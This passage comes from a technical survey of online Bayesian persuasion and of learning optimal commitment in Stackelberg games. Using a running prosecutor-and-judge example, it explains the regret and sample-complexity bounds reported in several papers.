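3. Among the schemes that are persuasive for every candidate, use linear programming to find the one with the highest payoff at the estimate.

With $|\Omega|$ states and $T$ rounds, the radius is

$$\varepsilon_t = \min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{|\Omega|}{t}}\left(1+\sqrt{\Phi\log T}\right),\; 2\right\}.$$

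The constant $\Phi$ sets how cautious the sender is. If $\Phi$ is above 20, the schemes are persuasive for the true prior in every round with probability at least $1-1/\sqrt{T}$.

This is extremely cautious in the courtroom. With a million cases and $\Phi = 20$, the prosecutor discloses everything for roughly the first 1,700 cases, because the candidates still include a guilt rate of zero. As the range of candidates narrows, he gradually reports more innocent defendants as guilty. In total, he wins about 33,000 fewer convictions than he would with the optimal scheme for a known prior, and his average conviction rate is 57%. A margin of five standard errors would still almost never fail, and it would cut the loss to about 6,400 convictions.

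Zu and colleagues prove that the sender's regret is of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{|\Omega|}}{p_0^2D}\sqrt{T\log T},$$

where $p_0$ is the minimum probability of a state and $D$ the minimum radius of an action's region. After $t$ rounds, the estimate of the prior is off by about $1/\sqrt{t}$, and the cost of guarding against an error is at most proportional to its size. Adding up $1/\sqrt{t}$ over $T$ rounds gives about $2\sqrt{T}$, and the logarithm comes from the extra caution needed to stay persuasive in every round. With the constants in their proof, the bound for the courtroom exceeds the number of cases until there are nearly three billion.

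The sender has to know $T$ in advance to set the radius. Restarting the algorithm over longer and longer blocks of rounds avoids this, but then the probability of ever making an unpersuasive recommendation no longer falls to zero.

The model assumes that the receiver follows recommendations that are persuasive for the true prior, though the receiver doesn't know the true prior either. Zu and colleagues justify this by appealing to the sender's reputation, since users may later find out whether the recommendations were in their interest. The assumption also holds for a judge who has counted the same past cases as the prosecutor, because her estimate of the prior is at the centre of his set of candidate priors.

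### Why counting can't do better

The prosecutor can't avoid a loss of order $\sqrt{T}$ by analysing his files more cleverly. After 10,000 cases, the standard error of his estimate is about 0.0046, so he can't reliably tell a rate of 0.3 from one of 0.2975. If he must be persuasive under both, he has to plan for 0.2975 even when the truth is 0.3. He then loses about 0.0036 convictions per case, or 36 over 10,000 cases. With a hundred times as many cases, the smallest difference he can detect is a tenth as large. His loss per case is then also about a tenth as large, so his total loss is about ten times as large.

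Zu and colleagues apply this argument to their game with thin wedges, where guarding against a small error is expensive. For large enough $T$, any algorithm that is persuasive in every round with probability at least $1-\beta$ has regret of at least

$$\frac{\sqrt{T}}{32Dp_0}$$

with probability at least $\tfrac12-2\beta$. The upper and lower bounds therefore match in $T$ and $D$, apart from the logarithmic factor.

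Allowing an occasional unpersuasive recommendation doesn't help much. Zu and colleagues prove that, in the same game, either the expected number of unpersuasive recommendations or the regret from the persuasive ones must be at least of order $\sqrt{T}$.

### Reading the prior from the receivers' actions

If judges know the true rate, a prosecutor can learn it from their verdicts. Li and Lin study this case in *Information Design with Unknown Prior*. A new receiver arrives each round, knows the true prior and the scheme, and takes the best action for that round. The sender knows the receivers' payoffs and sees their actions, but doesn't need to see the states.

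Suppose the prosecutor knows only that the rate of guilt is at most one half. If he reports G for all guilty defendants and a share $x$ of the innocent, a judge will convict on a G if $x$ is at most some threshold between 0 and 1. At a rate of 0.3, the threshold is 3/7, but he doesn't know the rate yet.

He begins with $x = 0.5$ and waits for the first G. The judge's posterior is 0.46, so she acquits, and he learns that the threshold is below 0.5. He then tries $x = 0.25$, which gives a posterior of 0.63. The next judge to see a G convicts, so the threshold is between 0.25 and 0.5. At $x = 0.375$ another judge convicts, and at $x = 0.4375$ another acquits. After four Gs, he knows the threshold is between 0.375 and 0.4375, so the rate of guilt is between 27.3% and 30.4%.

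Each G halves the range, so 20 of them locate the threshold to within one part in a million. Around the threshold, he sends a G in about 60% of cases, so the search takes about 33 cases. If he counted guilty defendants instead, 33 cases would give him a standard error of eight percentage points, and he would need about 200 billion cases to reduce it to one in a million.

With more than two states, Li and Lin isolate a pair of states by using a message that the sender sends only in those two. Suppose the receiver's best action is $a_1$ in state $\omega_1$ and something else in $\omega_2$. As the message becomes more common in $\omega_2$, the receiver eventually switches from $a_1$ to another action $\tilde a$. If this happens when the message is $\tau$ times as likely in $\omega_2$ as in $\omega_1$, the receiver must be indifferent there, so

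$$\frac{\mu(\omega_1)}{\mu(\omega_2)} = \tau\cdot\frac{u(\tilde a,\omega_2)-u(a_1,\omega_2)}{u(a_1,\omega_1)-u(\tilde a,\omega_1)}.$$

The sender finds $\tau$ by binary search and, knowing the receiver's payoffs $u$, uses it to compute the ratio of the two states' prior probabilities. If the receiver's best action is the same in both states, the message never changes the action, so the sender instead compares each of the two states with a third state where the best action is different, and divides one ratio by the other. Repeating this for all the states gives the whole prior.

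Once the estimate is accurate to order $1/T$, the sender makes the corresponding optimal scheme slightly safer and uses it for the remaining rounds. The sender loses order $1/T$ in each of these rounds, so the total loss over them stays bounded as $T$ grows. The search takes order $\log T$ rounds, so the total regret is also of order $\log T$. For the courtroom with a million cases, Li and Lin's formula bounds the loss at about 490 convictions.

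They also prove that no method achieves slower growth in general. In their hard example, the receiver takes the sender's preferred action only if the posterior falls in an interval of width about $1/T$. Each response rules out only a limited share of the interval's possible positions, so finding it takes order $\log T$ attempts, and each failed attempt lowers the sender's payoff by a fixed amount.

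### Two actions need even less

When the receiver has only two actions, the sender doesn't need to learn the whole prior. Suppose the sender always wants approval, and the receiver would refuse without further information. The best scheme recommends approval in every state where the receiver would agree. It then adds other states, starting with those where the sender gains the most per unit of harm to the receiver, and stops when a receiver who sees the recommendation is indifferent between approving and refusing.

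Li and Lin note that this order depends only on payoffs. The sender can therefore work it out without knowing the prior, and only has to learn where to stop. With 100 states, this means learning one number instead of the 99 needed to specify the prior.

Li and Lin approach the stopping point from the safe side in smaller and smaller steps, as Pan and colleagues do for a biased receiver. This reduces regret to order $\log\log T$. For a million courtroom cases, the bound is about 69 lost convictions.

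They prove a matching lower bound for senders who use two messages, by comparing the sender's problem to that of a seller who posts prices to learn how much a buyer will pay. They leave open whether a sender could do better with more messages.

### When the judges are still learning

Li and Lin's result is consistent with the $\sqrt{T}$ lower bound because the two senders have different data. In Zu and colleagues' model, the receivers don't know the prior, so the sender learns nothing new about it from their actions. Li and Lin's sender benefits from what the receivers already know about the prior, and the $\log T$ result doesn't count the data the receivers needed to learn it.

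The binary search can fail if the judges have only estimates. Suppose each has her own sample of 1,000 files, so that her estimate has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. The judges will almost always answer the prosecutor's first two questions as they would if they knew the true rate. But at $x = 0.4375$, a judge convicts if her estimate is above 30.4%, which happens 38% of the time. If she convicts, the prosecutor will conclude that the threshold is above 0.4375, when it is actually below. The search never returns to a range it has ruled out, so he would keep looking above 0.4375.

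He could ask several judges the same question and follow the majority. But if the threshold is close to his guess, their verdicts are close to a coin toss. Halving the difference he can detect takes about four times as many verdicts, just as halving the error in a count of past defendants takes four times as many defendants.

Even a successful search would find only the centre of the judges' estimates, so the prosecutor would still have to leave a margin for the spread around it.

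The search works better with a single judge whose belief is wrong but fixed, because it finds the belief she acts on, which is what the prosecutor needs to persuade her. If his choice of scheme depends on how often each state occurs, he still has to learn the true frequencies from past states.

### A receiver who lies to get better information

A judge who hears many cases may notice that her verdicts affect the evidence she gets later. If she acquits at $x = 0.375$, where she would otherwise convict, she loses about 0.07 in expected payoff, and the prosecutor concludes that she needs stronger evidence. If she could make him settle at $x = 0.25$ instead of 3/7, her verdicts would be right 82.5% of the time instead of 70%, a gain of 0.125 in every later case. To do this, she would have to keep acquitting despite convincing reports during his search, losing up to 0.26 each time.

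Li and Lin address this problem in *Learning to Design Information*. The receiver has a fixed subjective belief and plans ahead, but discounts a payoff $t$ rounds away by a factor of $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma < 1$. The sender knows the true distribution of states but not the receiver's belief, and counting how often each state occurs wouldn't reveal that belief.

Their example is a company that sells access to a large language model and charges by the amount of text processed. The company estimates internally whether the model can handle a request, then either recommends that the user continue or admits that the model probably can't help. The company always wants the user to continue. The user wants to pay only for useful answers, and might turn down good recommendations to make the company more selective.

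The solution is to delay the effect of the receiver's actions. The sender again runs a binary search, but after recording a response, waits $m$ more rounds before changing the scheme. By then, the most a lie can gain is worth only

$$\frac{\gamma^{m+1}}{1-\gamma}$$

to the receiver. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a wait of 65 rounds brings this below 0.01. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it takes 916 rounds.

The sender also ignores everything the receiver does during the wait. If those responses counted, the receiver could lie in the last round of the wait and benefit almost immediately. The receiver may still lie when nearly indifferent, but then the belief is close to the one being tested, so the lie causes only a small error in the estimate.

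The search takes order $\log T$ steps, and each step requires a wait of order $(\log T)/(1-\gamma)$, so the sender's regret is of order $(\log^2 T)/(1-\gamma)$.

Li and Lin show that this rate also holds against a more demanding benchmark, in which the sender knows the receiver's belief and plans all $T$ rounds together. This sender can threaten to permanently stop revealing information if the receiver disobeys. The receiver may then follow a recommendation that is slightly bad in the current round to keep getting useful information. Li and Lin find that the sender gains nothing from this threat in a two-state game much like the courtroom, but can gain from it in other games.

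When the threat matters, the usual way of making a scheme safe can backfire, because it makes each recommendation more convincing but may lower the receiver's overall payoff from future advice, and so weaken the incentive to obey now. Li and Lin avoid this by also mixing in some full disclosure, which the receiver always welcomes. The extra disclosure makes errors more harmful to the sender, who therefore has to estimate the belief to within order $1/T^2$ instead of $1/T$. Binary search can do this with only about twice as many steps.

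None of this works if the receiver is perfectly patient ($\gamma = 1$). The receiver can then benefit from lying however long the sender waits, and Li and Lin prove that regret must grow in proportion to $T$. They compare the problem to selling an item to a buyer with a private valuation. The buyer will always pretend to value the item less, so the seller can't collect the full value. In their example, the sender loses at least 1/16 per round for some belief that the receiver might hold.

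### When the receiver has another source

Judges may also hear evidence that the prosecutor never sees. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) studies a receiver who has two actions and gets a private signal each round from a fixed source. The sender knows the prior, the payoffs and the number of possible private signals, but not how likely each signal is in each state. After each round, the sender knows the state and the receiver's action. The paper's example is a shopping platform whose customers also read an independent review site.

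Suppose the judge also hears a witness who incriminates 80% of guilty defendants and 40% of innocent ones, and clears the rest. If the prosecutor's report alone would put the probability of guilt below 1/3, she always acquits. Between 1/3 and 3/4, she convicts only when the witness incriminates the defendant. Above 3/4, she always convicts.

The prosecutor can discover all this by gradually strengthening his reports. The conviction rate jumps at 1/3 and again at 3/4. The positions of the jumps show how strongly each kind of testimony moves the judge, and their sizes show how common it is. At the first jump, the conviction rate rises by 80 percentage points among the guilty and by 40 among the innocent, because the witness incriminates 80% of guilty defendants and 40% of innocent ones.

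If he ignores this knowledge and uses the 3/7 scheme as if there were no witness, 36% of defendants are convicted. His best scheme raises the conviction rate to 48% by bringing the judge to a 1/3 probability of guilt in 90% of cases and proving innocence in the rest.

With many states, the private signals can divide the space of beliefs into a very large number of regions. Vurankaya and Topcu avoid exploring each region by moving the posterior along a single line, from states where the receiver prefers one action to states where the receiver prefers the other. Each private signal that leaves the receiver in real doubt produces one jump along this line, so the sender has to find at most one jump per signal.

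Their algorithm explores first and then commits to one scheme, with regret of order $T^{3/4}$ up to logarithmic factors. Halving the average loss per round therefore takes about 16 times as many rounds. Learning is slow partly because the judge may now convict or acquit after the same report, so the prosecutor has to repeat it many times to estimate the conviction rate. If the error fell as the inverse square root of the number of repetitions, exploring and then committing would give regret of order $T^{2/3}$. The actual rate is worse because some reports nearly rule out a state, and the prosecutor then rarely sees how the judge behaves in that state.

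The number of exploration rounds needed grows only polynomially with the numbers of states and signals, but computing the final scheme can take exponential time. The result also requires every region of beliefs to have a minimum size that the sender knows.

### When the sender knows neither the prior nor the payoffs

Li and Lin's sender can infer the prior only because the receivers' payoffs are known. Suppose a judge convicts on a G only when $x$ is at most $3/7$. She may believe that 30% of defendants are guilty and convict at a posterior of 0.5 or higher, or believe that 20% are guilty and convict at 0.37 or higher. So the prosecutor can't infer how often each state occurs from her verdicts alone.

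In *Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue* (2024), Bacchiocchi and colleagues study a sender who knows neither the prior nor the payoffs. The sender learns how the receiver responds by trying different schemes, and how common each state is by observing which states occur. Regret is again of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that it can't grow more slowly in general. They also find that getting within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, and prove a lower bound of the same order.

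These rates omit a factor that depends on the size of the game. It grows polynomially if either the number of states or the number of actions is fixed, but exponentially if both grow together. Lower bounds show that some exponential growth is unavoidable. The sender may have to search for a small set of schemes that produce the desired response, and failed attempts reveal little about where that set is.

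The table lists what each sender has to learn and how fast. The last column shows how regret grows over $T$ rounds, except for Dughmi and Xu's sender, who draws new samples for every recommendation.

| Source | What the sender doesn't know | What the receiver knows | Data the sender uses | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dughmi and Xu | Prior | Prior | Fresh random states | About $n^2/\varepsilon^4$ samples to come within $\varepsilon$ |
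| Zu and colleagues | Prior | Not the prior | Past states | $\sqrt{T\log T}$ |
| Li and Lin, new receiver each round | Prior | Prior | Receivers' actions | $\log T$, or $\log\log T$ with two actions |
| Li and Lin, strategic receiver | Receiver's belief | Own fixed belief, which may be wrong | Receiver's actions, used after a delay | $\log^2 T$ |
| Vurankaya and Topcu | Receiver's private source | Prior and a private signal | States and actions | $T^{3/4}$ |
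| Bacchiocchi and colleagues | Prior and receiver's payoffs | Prior | States and actions | $\sqrt{T}$ |

### Leaders who learn a follower's payoffs

A leader in a Stackelberg game has a similar problem when the follower's payoffs are unknown. The leader can commit to a strategy, see how the follower responds, and try another. Unlike the sender, the leader chooses the whole probability distribution and has no prior to estimate. If the follower always plays a best response, the responses are free of noise, so binary search can locate decision boundaries very precisely.

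Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala studied this problem in 2009 in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*. Their algorithm tries random strategies to discover the follower's possible responses, then uses binary search to find the boundaries between them. It can then find the leader's best strategy by linear programming. Discovering the responses is the difficult part, because if the follower gives a certain response only in a tiny region of the leader's strategies, random trials may take exponentially long to find it.

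Peng, Shen and colleagues improved on this in *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* (2019). Their method needs only polynomially many trials if either player has a fixed number of actions. They also show that the number of trials must grow exponentially when both players' numbers of actions grow, much as in persuasion with unknown payoffs.

Both methods rely on restrictive assumptions about the game. Bacchiocchi and colleagues remove these assumptions in *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (2024). They also point out that a real leader can specify probabilities only to a finite number of digits. An algorithm that doesn't control how many digits it needs may use exponentially many samples.

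Noisy payoffs create a different obstacle. Bai, Jin and colleagues, in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Stackelberg Equilibria in General-Sum Games*, from 2021, study players who learn both sides' payoffs from random samples. In their simplest model, the leader chooses a single action $a$ and the follower responds with $b$. Write $\text{BR}_\varepsilon(a)$ for the responses that are within $\varepsilon$ of the follower's best, and $v(a,b)$ for the leader's payoff. Samples that determine the follower's payoffs only to within about $\varepsilon$ may leave the leader short of the optimum by

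$$\max_a\min_{b\in\text{BR}_0(a)}v(a,b)\;-\;\max_a\min_{b\in\text{BR}_\varepsilon(a)}v(a,b).$$

For example, suppose the leader has only one action, or one that is clearly better than the rest. The follower gets 0.51 from a response that gives the leader 1, and 0.50 from one that gives the leader 0. The leader's exact value is 1, but a leader who can't tell 0.51 from 0.50 can guarantee only 0.

Bai and colleagues show that when the leader has $A$ actions and the follower has $B$, on the order of $AB/\varepsilon^2$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to bring the leader within this gap plus $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. They also prove that no algorithm can remove the gap in general.

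The prosecutor can usually avoid such a loss by lowering $x$ slightly, but a leader who must choose a single action cannot make this kind of adjustment.
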